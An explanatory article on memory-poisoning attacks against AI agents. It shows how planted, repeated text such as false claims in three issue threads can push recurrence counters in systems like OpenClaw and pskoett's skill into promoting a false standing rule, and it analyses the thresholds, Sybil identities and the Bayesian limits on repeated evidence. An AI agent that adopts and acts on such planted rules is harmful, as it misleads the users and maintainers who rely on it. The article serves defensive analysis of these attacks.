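# Adversarial inflation of evidence to get rules promoted into agent memory

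## How agents turn repeated observations into standing rules

Adversarial inflation of evidence is an attack on AI agents that learn from repetition. Some agents take notes as they work and promote a note that keeps recurring to a standing rule, which they load and follow in later sessions. Promotion usually depends on a count of repetitions. An attacker who can place text where the agent reads may be able to supply enough repetitions alone to reach the threshold.

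An agent here is a large language model running in a loop. The model produces output, the surrounding software carries out any action the output calls for (running a command, opening a web page, editing a file), and the result goes into the model's input for the next step. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes agents similarly in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. It also notes that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel in these applications, so an attacker can hide a command in what looks like data.

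*How Claude remembers your project*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, explains that each session begins with a fresh context window, the limited input available to the model. Without memory, an agent that had worked out how a project builds its code would have to work it out again in the next session. Claude Code uses text files to carry information between sessions. People write instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, and the agent keeps its own notes, which Anthropic calls auto memory, based on corrections and whatever it judges useful for later. Both load at the start of every session, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's notes are included.

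Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, divide an agent's long-term memory into facts, records of past attempts, and procedures to follow. They rate procedures as the higher-impact target for an attacker because procedures directly govern what the agent does.

### From a note to a rule

The developer pskoett's *self-improvement*, a small published system, shows the whole path from observation to standing rule. It is a skill, meaning a file of instructions that an agent can load, and it tells coding agents how to learn from their mistakes. Suppose the agent tries to install a project's dependencies with npm and fails because the project uses a different tool, pnpm. That failure is an observation, meaning one recorded occurrence that counts towards keeping a pattern. The agent writes it into a log file with a short key that names the pattern, a recurrence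 count of one, and the dates it first and last saw the pattern. The log is provisional. The agent consults it before large tasks but does not routinely follow it.

When something similar happens again, the agent searches the log for the matching key and raises that entry's count. Once the count is high enough and two other conditions are met, the agent shortens the entry to a line such as "use pnpm, not npm" and adds it to CLAUDE.md or a similar file. These files are curated memory, the small store that the agent loads every time it runs.

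Larger systems add an intermediate consolidation step, in which the agent condenses recent notes and transcripts into lasting memory. The term comes from the study of human memory, where it means the slow process by which single experiences become general knowledge. The open-source agent OpenClaw calls its version dreaming. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes a job that runs by default at three each morning. The job sorts recent notes and session transcripts, looks for recurring themes, and then scores the candidates. Those that pass every threshold can enter a curated file named MEMORY.md. OpenClaw also counts how often the agent's own searches retrieve a note, so an observation need not be an event in the world.

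Consolidation loses information even when nobody interferes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory and had it write and rewrite lessons from their correct solutions. With the resulting memory in its input, the model failed on 46% of the puzzles. So a consolidated rule may already differ from the evidence behind it.

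### Why designers count

Each line in curated memory takes up context in every session, and Anthropic advises keeping each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines because the model follows longer files less reliably. Most of what happens to an agent in a working day, such as a server timeout, a user's mistyped path or an unexplained test failure, isn't worth that space. Designers want an easy way to separate such accidents from regularities, and recurrence is the obvious candidate. Anthropic tells its users to add a line when Claude makes the same mistake "a second time". An early version of OpenClaw's documentation page *Dreaming (experimental)* describes the purpose as keeping memory on "durable, repeated context instead of one-off details". ClawHub's *Strict Self-Improving Agent (Rule of 3)*, a skill listed in the registry for OpenClaw add-ons, requires three recurrences to keep random bugs from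 bloating the agent's instructions.

Requiring repeated observations can filter out accidents very well, and the agent only needs to keep a count. Suppose, with invented rates, that a particular accident turns up in 2% of tasks and a genuine regularity in 20%, and that the agent does 30 tasks in a month. If one occurrence were enough for a rule, the accident would have about a 45% chance of becoming one. If the agent waits for three occurrences, that chance drops to about 2%, while the genuine regularity still has about a 96% chance of becoming a rule.

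The calculation assumes that tasks are independent, so an accident in one task doesn't make the same accident more likely in the next. This is roughly right for timeouts and typing errors, but it fails completely when someone produces the occurrences on purpose.

### ExpeL's voting list

The idea of keeping score on lessons goes back at least to *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which described an agent that learned from practice tasks without retraining the model. The agent attempted each task several times if it had to. GPT-4 then compared failed and successful attempts at the same task, looked for common practice across successes at different tasks, and maintained a list of general insights.

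ExpeL's model used four operations to maintain its list of insights. ADD put a new insight on the list with an importance count of two. UPVOTE and EDIT each raised the count by one, DOWNVOTE lowered it by one, and an insight whose count reached zero dropped off the list. The model could perform at most four operations per round, and at most one on each existing insight, so a single batch of evidence could not raise the same rule's count twice. Zhao and colleagues explain the counts as protection against honest error, since even a successful attempt can be clumsy and teach the wrong lesson.

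With the full method, the agent correctly answered 39% of questions from HotpotQA, which require looking things up in Wikipedia. A standard agent without the learned material scored 28%, and one given insights that the researchers had written by hand scored 32%. On simulated household tasks, the agent using the full method succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 40% for the standard agent. The examples of past successes that the agent retrieved also contributed to these gains, so the results don't isolate the effect of the voting.

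ExpeL put a new insight into the agent's instructions as soon as the model added it, and used votes only to decide whether to keep it. Later designs wait until a pattern has recurred before adding it. Outsiders also had little chance to influence ExpeL's votes, because the same model cast all of them, based on the agent's own attempts at tasks the researchers had chosen. An agent that works on the open internet doesn't have this protection.

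### The vocabulary of the attack

Indirect prompt injection means placing text in a page, email or file to influence an agent that reads it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, most of them from 2025. In the coding scenarios, the planted text was in comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed code changes, where coding agents can read text written by strangers.

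Researchers usually report such results as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. In the competition, it ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom have these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks confined to one turn, but an attacker who targets memory can use more than one. The models have also changed since then, and Gray Swan, the company that runs the competition, repeated it through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

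The definition of a successful attack varies by study. Dziemian and colleagues generally required the agent to carry out the harmful action and leave no trace of it in its reply to the user. Dash and colleagues count a memory attack as successful once the store contains the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it, regardless of what the agent does later.

A Sybil identity is one of several identities that a single party operates to appear to be many parties, such as one of five accounts with the same owner on a code-hosting site. Inflated evidence is a broader term for observations that look independent but that one party planted to raise a count. Provenance is the record of where a memory came from and how it was transformed. A system with good provenance can trace three notes back to the accounts behind them, which may reveal that all three belong to strangers. Dash and colleagues found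 no robust mechanism for such tracing in current systems, though OpenClaw's current documentation describes a check that discards candidates of untrusted origin before consolidation.

### Three kinds of attacker

An attacker's access determines how they can change a count. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) groups published attacks in a similar way.

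The **outside publisher** can only post content that the agent may come across, such as a web page or a bug report. NIST calls this capability resource control. This attacker cannot see the memory or speak as the user, and has to guess what the agent will record. Dash and colleagues assume this kind of attacker throughout.

A **hostile user** talks to the agent directly, which NIST calls query access. The danger is greatest where many people share one agent and one memory. Because pskoett's skill tells the agent to log user corrections, a false correction goes straight into the evidence without any disguise.

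The **store writer** can change the memory itself. Counting recurrences doesn't protect against this attacker, who can write the rule directly or raise the count. Preventing this is mostly a matter of file permissions, but that protection can be weak. For example, pskoett lets teams keep the log in their shared code repository, where the recurrence count is a line of plain text and is only as safe as the team's review of incoming changes.

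The success rate of attackers who can write to the memory store is therefore poor evidence of how often an outside publisher would succeed. The attackers who need to inflate the count of observations are mainly outside publishers and, to a lesser extent, hostile users.

### Three issue threads

Suppose a coding agent helps maintain an open-source project by sorting incoming bug reports and fixing some of the bugs. For both jobs, it reads the project's public issue threads, where anyone with an account can post. It follows pskoett's rule and promotes a pattern after at least three observations, across at least two distinct tasks, within 30 days. It also follows the same text's advice to "promote aggressively", and nobody approves the promotions.

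An attacker opens three threads from three accounts, each repeating the same false claim about how developers should set up the project. If the agent logs the claim each time it encounters it, reading each thread once brings the count to three.

| Day | What the agent is doing | What it reads | Observations | Distinct tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorting new reports | First thread | 1 | 1 |
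| 1 | Sorting new reports | Second thread | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | Fixing a bug | Third thread | 3 | 2 |

On day 9 all three conditions hold, and the claim becomes a rule. The counter worked correctly. Three independent developers who had each run into a real problem would have produced an identical table.

The "two distinct tasks" condition depends on what the agent was doing when it read the threads, and the 30-day window depends on when it read them. Neither condition tests whether the threads came from independent authors. The log's source field doesn't identify a thread's author either, since its three suggested values are conversation, error and user feedback. The counter would have reached the same total if one account had opened all three threads, so the three accounts were unnecessary here, and Sybil identities matter only once a defender counts accounts.

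Later versions of the skill add safeguards. Tessl's *self-improvement*, an entry in another skill registry, keeps the same three numbers but instructs the agent to promote selectively, read the supporting entries, and show a person the proposed change before writing it. An audit of a closely related skill by the same developer, ClawHub's *Self-Improving Agent* (2026), had recommended that kind of approval because incorrect entries could persist and influence the agent's later behaviour. The example here uses the unattended version to isolate the counter's effect.

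Two questions decide whether the example describes a real danger. Can planted content move the counter? The table assumes that the agent logs a stranger's claim as something it has learned, three times over, and recognises the three as one pattern. An agent might well do neither. On the other hand, repetition can also work where no explicit counter exists. Dash and colleagues describe a class of attack in which a claim, repeated word for word or in paraphrase across several inputs, survives summarisation because the model takes repetition as a sign of importance. (Some attacks on memory need no repetition at all, only a single write.)

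An agent loads its curated memory file every session, so the attacker doesn't have to rely on a search to find the planted rule, but the agent may still not obey it. Anthropic describes both of Claude Code's memory systems as "context, not enforced configuration", and warns that when two rules conflict the model may pick one arbitrarily. The attack's overall success rate is therefore the chance that an attempt produces a rule multiplied by the chance that the agent acts on that rule. If half of all attempts produced a rule, and the agent acted on such a rule a fifth of the time, one attempt in ten would succeed. Lin and colleagues make a related point about an experiment that measured the writing of planted memories separately from their later use, noting that the rate of use among memories already stored is not the success rate of the whole attack.

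## What the promotion thresholds of released agents count

Whether planted text can inflate a count depends on what the system counts. Several released systems require a count of three before they promote a pattern, but they count different things. pskoett's self-improvement skill counts occurrences in the agent's work, such as a failed command or a correction from the user. OpenClaw counts something closer to the number of times a note that the agent has already stored comes up again. Someone who posts on public pages can affect the skill's count much more directly than OpenClaw's.

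OpenClaw publishes the most detailed rules, and its developers have changed them several times since dreaming first appeared as an experiment in spring 2026.

### OpenClaw's nightly sweep

During the day the agent appends observations to a dated note file. At night, dreaming works through recent material in three phases. OpenClaw's documentation described them this way in late November 2026:

- **Light phase.** The software reads recent daily notes, session transcripts and records of past memory searches. It drops duplicate signals and stages individual lines as candidates.
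- **REM phase.** It looks for recurring themes in the same material and writes short reflections on them.
- **Deep phase.** It scores the candidates, applies three gates, and passes the survivors on for writing to MEMORY.md.

Only the deep phase can change MEMORY.md, but the light and REM phases each leave a reinforcement signal that adds a little to a candidate's later score. The deep phase rereads the daily note before writing, so a person can prevent a bad line's promotion by deleting it from the note before then.

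Candidates that pass the gates go to a language model, which compares them with the current MEMORY.md and decides whether to add each one, merge it with an existing entry or use it to replace an outdated one. The model returns only these decisions, and ordinary software builds the new file from the candidates' text. The software rejects a rewrite that would lose more than a quarter of the existing entries. If the model is unavailable or its rewrite fails the checks, OpenClaw appends the candidates to the file instead. On those nights no model judges the candidates, although a separate check on their origin still applies.

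Dreaming originally had several competing modes, only one of which could run at a time. Version 4.5 replaced them with the three cooperating phases, according to *OpenClaw 4.5–4.12* (OpenClaws.io Team, 2026). Dreaming was still off by default on 8 July 2026, but the release notes in OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* list "default-on dreaming", so a person who installs OpenClaw now gets nightly promotion without turning it on.

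### What the score requires

The deep phase combines six signals. The weights in the table were the same in July and November 2026. The last two columns give the lowest value each signal can have and still reach a threshold of 0.80 or 0.75 when the other five are at their maximum.

| Signal | Weight | What it measures | Minimum at 0.80 | Minimum at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.30 | How well the entry matched, on average, when retrieved | 1/3 | 1/6 |
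| Frequency | 0.24 | How many short-term signals the entry has gathered | 1/6 | 0 |
| Query diversity | 0.15 | How many different queries brought it up | 0 | 0 |
| Recency | 0.15 | How fresh the entry is | 0 | 0 |
| Consolidation | 0.10 | How strongly it recurs over several days | 0 | 0 |
| Conceptual richness | 0.06 | How many concept tags its text and file path yield | 0 | 0 |

These minimums assume that every signal runs from 0 to 1, and they leave out the boost from the light and REM phases. The weights add up to 1 and relevance has a weight of 0.30, so the other five signals contribute at most 0.70. To reach 0.80, relevance has to supply the remaining 0.10, which requires a value of at least 0.10/0.30, or 1/3. Frequency has a weight of 0.24, so it has to supply 0.04, which requires a value of at least 0.04/0.24, or 1/6. If the threshold is 0.75, frequency can be zero, because the other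 five signals can reach 0.76.

A candidate can therefore score zero on query diversity and still reach either threshold. Diversity limits promotion mainly through a separate minimum number of distinct queries, which applies however high the score is.

Recurrence over several days has no such gate. A candidate with all its evidence from one day and a consolidation score of zero can still reach 0.75 with a relevance of 0.5 if everything else is at its maximum. To reach 0.80, it would need a relevance of 2/3. Designers who consider spacing over time essential would have to make it a separate condition, as pskoett's skill does with distinct tasks.

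The minimum for relevance is also weaker than it looks. In November 2026, OpenClaw's *Memory configuration reference* gave 0.35 as the default minimum score for a memory search to return a match. If promotion uses the same scale, a note returned by a search will usually have cleared both 1/3 and 1/6. Low relevance still makes promotion harder, because a candidate with a relevance of 0.35 needs about 92% of the points available from the other five signals to reach 0.75.

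### Which defaults are current

Third-party guides give the default gates as a score of 0.8, three recalls and three distinct queries. These were the official figures on 24 May 2026, when OpenClaw's documentation also listed a 14-day half-life for recency and a maximum age of 30 days. The score has since dropped to 0.75. In late November, OpenClaw's *Memory*, the reference page for the memory commands, gave that score, with three recalls and three distinct queries, for both the nightly sweep and manual promotion.

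The date of the change is less clear. OpenClaw's documentation from 9 July already lists 0.75 for the manual command. The nightly sweep may have adopted the same threshold in version 2026.8.1, whose release notes mention promotion "at calibrated defaults". The lower threshold matters a little for inflated evidence because it halves the minimum relevance and removes the minimum frequency.

An even earlier version, from early April 2026, set different thresholds for each mode. The nightly "core" mode required a score of 0.75, three recalls and two queries. A mode that ran every six hours required a score of 0.85, four recalls and three queries, and one that ran every twelve hours required a score of 0.80, three recalls and three queries. That version used only four signals, with frequency and relevance weighted at 0.35 each and query diversity and recency at 0.15 each.

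Operators could also set their own gates. Test code that OpenClaw (2026) published in April accepts custom values for all three and falls back to the defaults if a value is negative. By November, the configuration reference no longer listed the gates among the user settings, and they were "fixed" according to the page on dreaming, although someone running promotion by hand can still override them for that run. Most installations therefore probably use the same published values.

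### A note promoted with no recalls

A user's log from April 2026 indicates that a note did not always have to turn up in three searches to be promoted, although the name "recall count" suggests that it did. In *The Architecture of Forgetting*, contexthorizon published the entries that OpenClaw added to MEMORY.md on 26 April. Two entries about a draft blog post scored 0.926, and a third entry scored 0.894. All three were annotated "recalls=0".

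The user doesn't mention changing any settings. If the gate was at its default of three, something other than searches must have satisfied it, most likely the sweep's own reading of the daily notes. OpenClaw's November documentation says that the ranking signals come from both memory recalls and "daily-ingestion passes" (the sweep's passes over the notes), and it defines frequency as the number of short-term signals rather than the number of searches.

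The scores suggest that the sweep also contributed in a second way. Each entry also had an average of 0.620. If this is the relevance signal, the six signals together can reach at most 0.886 (0.70 from the other five, plus 0.30 times 0.62). All three entries scored higher, so the rest must have come from the light and REM phase boost, which added at least 0.04 to the top two entries. A boost of 0.04 is enough to lift a candidate with a base score of 0.71 over today's threshold.

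The light phase's report for the same material showed a confidence of 0.62 for lines with no recalls. The system may therefore have assigned the promoted entries' "relevance" when it read the note, rather than measuring how well the note had answered anyone's question. One user's log can't establish how the counter works in general, and the code has changed since April. But the log does show that a label such as "recall count" is poor evidence of what a gate requires.

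### Counting occurrences and counting recalls

An occurrence counter goes up when the agent encounters a pattern, for instance in a log file, a web page or a user's correction. Anyone who can produce text or events that the agent will encounter can help raise it. A recall counter goes up when the agent searches its own memory and retrieves a stored note. Users' questions and tasks trigger these searches.

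Reading the three issue threads described earlier can take the count in pskoett's skill from zero to three, but it adds nothing to a pure recall counter. The agent would first have to write the false claim into a daily note, and later searches would have to return that note three times, for three different queries. The attacker controls neither the searches nor their timing.

Extra copies also help less against a recall counter. The markers in contexthorizon's MEMORY.md identify each candidate by the file and the line numbers it came from. If the same claim enters the notes on three days, this scheme treats it as three candidates with separate histories, each of which has to pass the gates by itself. (The current version may recognise repeated claims in some other way.)

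In OpenClaw, a recall mostly shows that a note resembles what people ask about. A search returns up to six results by default, and test code that OpenClaw published in April indicates that each result the agent receives can count as a recall. The count doesn't depend on whether the agent used the note in its answer or whether the answer was right. OpenClaw's architecture page of late July 2026 therefore overstates what a recall shows when it defends recall counting by saying that a memory graduates "because it kept being useful, not because it was written confidently".

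contexthorizon gives an example that involved no attacker. The agent reported one day that the user's tonsil had finally healed, though the user had never had trouble with a tonsil. The user's best guess is that a meeting recording made in a café had picked up a stranger's conversation, which the agent transcribed and copied into a daily note. Dreaming hadn't promoted the claim, but contexthorizon worked out how it might have: the note was recent and distinctive, and the agent's daily health tracking could have kept bringing it up. Dreaming, the user concluded, "can only measure how often something gets recalled."

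The stranger in the café was in the same position as an outside publisher. A single remark reached the daily note, and the owner's own routine could then have supplied all the repetition.

A recall counter thus shifts power from people who publish text to people who ask the agent questions. This works well for a personal agent with one owner, but less well for an agent in a group chat, where a hostile user can ask about the same subject in three different ways.

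### When the system raises its own count

Counting recalls can make a memory seem better supported each time the agent uses it, even when nothing new has happened outside the agent. Plain occurrence counting has the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose an agent stores a claim, later retrieves it, and repeats it in a conversation. The software saves a transcript of that conversation, and the nightly sweep reads it, finds the claim again, and may treat it as fresh evidence.

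OpenClaw's July page lists such recall loops among the classic failures of agents that run continuously. It cites unnamed production audits in which the overwhelming majority of automatically captured memories were restatements of the system's own prompts, noise from periodic status checks, or recall loops.

To avoid treating recalled notes as new memories, OpenClaw attaches a structural marker to each stored note it inserts into the agent's input. The sweep removes the marked text from the transcript before it looks for memories to store. In the page's words, "A fact recalled one hundred times stays one fact." OpenClaw also stops scheduled jobs, periodic status checks and sub-agents (helpers started by the main agent) from producing candidates for promotion, since these can repeat the same text many times a day with no person involved.

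The rule stops repeated retrievals from creating duplicate candidates, but they can still raise a single candidate's recall count, because the counter is meant to measure retrieval. The boost from the light and REM phases works in a similar way. OpenClaw's command reference describes it as a reward for "repeated dreaming revisits", so a candidate gains from having been reviewed before. According to OpenClaw, the boost is small and decays with time, which limits its effect. The scores in contexthorizon's log show a boost of at least 0.04, which would have to be slightly larger to exceed the 0.05 gap between the old threshold of 0.80 and the present 0.75.

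Marking can also miss a recalled claim, because it identifies only text that the software inserted, and an agent that has read a recalled note may repeat the claim in its own words. OpenClaw's documentation describes the removal of "runtime-marked recalled context", which may not include a paraphrase in the agent's reply.

A change in the documentation's wording between July and November suggests that OpenClaw's developers also tightened the measure of query diversity. On 8 July, the documentation defined it as the number of distinct "query/day contexts" in which an entry surfaced. This seems to mean that if an agent asked its memory the same question on three mornings, it would produce three contexts, so a scheduled daily briefing could have raised the count on its own. The November definition counts distinct interactive queries, which excludes scheduled jobs and repeats of the same query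 on different days.

The REM phase has a similar problem. In contexthorizon's April report, it gave the theme "assistant" a confidence of 1.00, based on 532 memories. The user was working on a product feature called Assistant. But part of the evidence came from chat transcripts, which commonly label the agent's turns with the same word, so some of those 532 hits may have been the agent's output. OpenClaw's release notes for version 2026.8.1 include a fix that filters "junk topics" from this phase.

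Other systems accept the loop as part of the design. The undated documentation page *Core Promotion* describes how the cognitive-memory library promotes an entry to its core tier on three conditions: how often the system has accessed it, how stable it is, and in how many sessions it has come up. Stability grows when retrievals are spread out over time. According to the page, 100 accesses in a single session won't promote a memory, because they fail the session condition. This protects well against a burst of repetition, but does little against a memory that the system retrieves in many sessions because it resembles an everyday task.

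### Skills and instincts

In pskoett's skill, a repeat that OpenClaw's light phase would discard as a duplicate is exactly what makes the counter go up.

The count therefore depends on how well the agent matches new events to old keys. If the agent gives each planted claim its own key, the counts for those claims stay at one and the attack fails. If it groups loosely related events under one key, a single planted claim may be counted with two genuine observations and bring the total to the threshold.

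The instincts system, part of a collection of add-ons called Everything Claude Code, uses a confidence value instead of a plain count. In the early 2026 version, it records what the agent does in each project, and a background model turns repeated patterns into short rules called instincts. Each instinct's confidence rises as its pattern recurs. An instinct applies to only one project at first, and qualifies for use in every project once it has appeared in at least two with an average confidence of at least 0.8.

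Requiring a habit to appear in two projects is a sensible test of whether it is general, because a preference that comes from one codebase's unusual setup will seldom turn up in another. Appearing in two projects is weaker evidence of independent sources, because both projects often depend on the same public library, and the agent may read the same page of documentation in each. The system can also confirm its own lessons, because an agent that follows an instinct produces the behaviour the instinct describes, which gives the recorder another instance of the pattern.

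Version 0.2.3 of engramai, a memory library, looks for clusters of frequently used memories and suggests promoting them to files such as MEMORY.md, but leaves the promotion itself to someone else. Clustering can reveal that several differently worded notes make the same point. It doesn't by itself show whether the notes came from one person or several, which a person reviewing the suggestion would want to know.

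### Who can move each count

The table compares the systems whose promotion rules include numbers. The "Repeats" column shows how each system handles duplicates and how its count rises. The last column uses the three kinds of attacker introduced earlier.

| System and date | Rule | One observation | Repeats | Does a person approve? | Who could move the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, early April 2026, core mode | Score 0.75, 3 recalls, 2 queries | A memory search that returns the note | Recalls of the same candidate add up | No, but the user had to switch dreaming on | Hostile user; store writer; outside publisher if the agent notes the claim and searches return it |
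| OpenClaw, late November 2026 | Score 0.75, 3 recalls, 3 queries | A recall, or a pass over the daily notes | Light phase drops duplicate signals; recalled text is not learned again | No, but the user can review and restore changes afterwards | Store writer; hostile user in part; outside publisher only if the origin check fails |
| pskoett's skill, undated | 3 occurrences, 2 tasks, 30 days | An error, correction or lesson that the agent logs | Agent matches the key and adds one | No in the unattended version; yes in Tessl's | All three |
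| Instincts, early 2026 | Confidence 0.8 on average, 2 projects | A pattern in the agent's recorded work | Recurrence raises confidence | The user runs a promotion command | Store writer; hostile user; outside publisher if the content changes what the agent does |

In current OpenClaw, the origin check is based on who supplied a candidate's text, and it excludes messages from anyone but the owner. The definition of query diversity mentions interactive queries but doesn't specify whose. A hostile participant in a shared conversation might therefore be unable to get their own false claim promoted, yet still be able to raise the count of a note that the owner wrote. This would do less harm, but it could turn an outdated or badly worded note into a standing rule.

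OpenClaw's developers don't try to use counts to protect against someone who can write to the memory store. On the July page, they place the memory files inside the operator's trust boundary because, they argue, any process that can edit the files already controls the agent's workspace. Handwritten notes remain eligible for promotion without further checks.

Several of these systems require variety as well as repetition, which they measure by counting distinct tasks, queries, sessions or projects in the agent's own work. None of the numeric rules in the table requires observations to come from different authors. To add such a rule, a system would have to record who wrote each observation.

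## What repeated reports prove in theory

A system that recorded authors could require three different people instead of three repetitions. How much this would help depends on whether the three could all have been wrong for the same reason. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts numbers on this. Its simplest version uses odds, in which a probability of 1% becomes 1 to 99:

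*odds after the reports = odds before the reports × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting these reports if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting them if it is false.

Suppose an agent gives odds of 1 to 99 to a claim about how a project must be set up. Suppose also, using invented rates, that each time the subject comes up, a supporting report appears with probability 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. One report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and raises the odds to 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%.

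Two reports are independent here if someone who already knew whether the claim was true couldn't use one to help predict the other. The ratios of independent reports multiply, so three of them multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The agent should then give the claim odds of 125 to 99, or a probability of about 56%. If two of the reports were copied from the first, they would have followed it whether or not the claim was true, so the factor stays at 5 and the probability at about 5%.

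An agent seldom knows which of these cases it is in. Say there is a 10% chance that the three reports share a source, and that otherwise they are independent. If the claim is true, three reports appear with probability 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1625. If it is false, they appear with probability 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109. The ratio is about 15, which raises the claim's probability to only 13%.

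A fairly small chance of copying thus removes most of the evidence that repeated reports provide. Three independent people would all make the same mistake only once in a thousand cases, so when three people report the same false claim, they got it from a common source more than 90% of the time.

### The limit that an attacker sets

Now suppose an attacker may be planting reports. Let *a* be the probability that, if the claim is false, the attacker plants as many supporting reports as the agent is looking for. The probability of seeing the reports when the claim is false is then at least *a*, because planting is one way for them to appear. The probability of seeing them when the claim is true is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1/*a*, however many reports arrive.

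If *a* is 5%, repetition can multiply the odds by at most 20, so a claim that starts at odds of 1 to 99 can't rise above a probability of about 17%. Repetition alone could bring that claim to 50% only if *a* were at most 1 in 99, and to 90% only if *a* were at most about 1 in 900.

The table gives the factor by which the odds change when each of the first few occasions produces a supporting report. In the last column, reports are independent unless an attacker plants them, and the attacker promotes only false claims.

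| Reports, all agreeing | Independent | Copies of one report | 10% chance of a common source | 1% chance of planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 25 | 5 | 14.5 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 125 | 5 | 14.9 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 5 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 5 | 5.1 | 0.1 |

In the last two columns the factor rises and then falls. A true claim would rarely produce ten reports on ten occasions, since each occasion has only a 50% chance of producing one. But a single source or attacker can supply ten about as easily as one. With a 1% chance of planting, ten reports on ten occasions are evidence against the claim. If the attacker were as likely to promote true claims as false ones, the factor would settle near 1. The factor also stays far below the ceiling of 100, which it could approach only if a true claim were almost certain to produce the reports.

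The value of *a* depends on the claim. Few people would gain from convincing an agent that a test suite runs slowly on Windows, but more would gain from convincing it that a project requires a particular package. Attackers choose which claims to plant, so the average rate of planting across everything an agent reads would greatly underestimate *a* for the claims that matter most.

### What this means for a threshold of three

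In the earlier example of filtering out accidents, a genuine regularity passes a threshold of three about 96% of the time and an accident about 2% of the time, so passing multiplies the odds that a pattern is genuine by about 44. Raising the threshold to five increases that factor to about 2,500, but a genuine regularity then passes only 74% of the time.

If there is also a 5% chance that someone plants enough observations to pass whichever threshold applies, the factor is about 13.5 with a threshold of three and 14.8 with a threshold of five. The higher threshold is more than fifty times better against accidents but hardly better against the attacker. At a 10% chance of planting, the higher threshold is slightly worse, because it still rejects more genuine regularities.

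This assumes that an attacker who can supply three observations can supply five. If each one costs money or risks exposure, *a* falls as the threshold rises, so a higher threshold does help. In the example where an attacker opens three issue threads, opening two more would add very little expense or risk.

A plain count also leaves out the occasions without a report. With the rates from the start of this section, each of these multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.5/0.9, because a missing report is more likely if the claim is false. Three reports on three occasions multiply the odds by 125. Three reports on ten occasions multiply them by about 2, and three on twelve make the claim less likely than before. pskoett's skill would treat all three cases alike if they fell within its 30-day window.

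Requiring three reports for every kind of rule in effect assumes that *a* is the same for a formatting preference as for an instruction to download software. By this arithmetic, the standard of evidence should depend on how much someone would gain from a false rule, and above some level of gain no number of reports is enough.

### Why it is hard to count people

An agent could try to keep *a* low by accepting one report per person. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how difficult this is when no central authority vouches for identities. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, which may store copies of a file on several strangers' computers so that no single bad computer can destroy it. This protection fails if one computer is posing as all of them.

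In Douceur's model, participants know one another only through messages. They have limited computing power, though enough for ordinary encryption, and no trusted authority certifies their identities. The other assumptions favor defenders, since every message arrives and nobody can jam the network. A participant can check a newcomer directly or rely on others to vouch for it.

A direct check has to demand something that one participant couldn't do for two identities at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proved two limits on such checks:

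- The weakest honest participant has to be able to pass, so an attacker with ten times that participant's resources can pass as ten identities.
- Unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, an attacker can reuse the same computer for one identity after another, without limit.

Letting accepted identities vouch for newcomers doesn't prevent this. If three accepted identities are enough to admit a newcomer, an attacker who controls three can admit any number of others. If honest participants check newcomers at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can get several identities accepted by showing a different one to each group of three. With 300 honest participants, the attacker can get 100 identities accepted this way.

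Douceur concluded that a defence without an authority would need nearly equal resources for all participants, simultaneous checks across the whole system, and a rule that more participants must vouch for an identity than are faulty. None of these is realistic in a large network. An authority can also be implicit, such as the body that allocates internet addresses, and Douceur warned that an unrelated technical change can remove such protection without anyone noticing.

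A code-hosting site is an implicit authority too, but usually a weak one for this purpose, because people pass its sign-up check one at a time and the same person can pass it again later. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* credits Douceur with proving that only trusted certification could eliminate the attack. The survey adds that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each participant gets just one certificate, and that in practice this takes a manual or in-person check.

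### Weighting sources by reputation

If an agent can't limit the number of identities, it could give unknown ones little weight. A reputation function takes a network of who trusts whom and assigns each member a score. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on who the members are. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function resists Sybil identities, apart from useless ones such as giving everyone the same score.

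An attacker can copy the whole network with Sybil identities, creating one for each real member and the same links between them. A symmetric function treats the copy and the original identically, so the Sybil that corresponds to the most trusted member gets that member's score.

An attacker often needs far less than a full copy. Loiseau (2016) states a stronger version of the theorem in *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides, in which the function fails even if the attacker may add only one identity. PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, is symmetric in its usual form. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008) explain in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* that a page can often multiply its PageRank by three or four by exchanging links with one other page. A count of accounts is also symmetric, because every account adds one.

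Asymmetric functions can do better because they measure trust from a chosen starting point, such as the agent's owner. One of them treats trust as water flowing through pipes from the owner and scores each member by the largest flow that can reach it. Sybil identities that only the attacker vouches for are downstream of the attacker, so none can receive more flow than the attacker does.

The literature uses two standards for such functions. Under the value standard, Sybil identities can't raise the attacker's score. Under the rank standard, they can't move the attacker past anyone else. According to Loiseau's slides, the flow method meets only the value standard, while PathRank, a related method based on paths, meets both. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes the flow method as meeting both.

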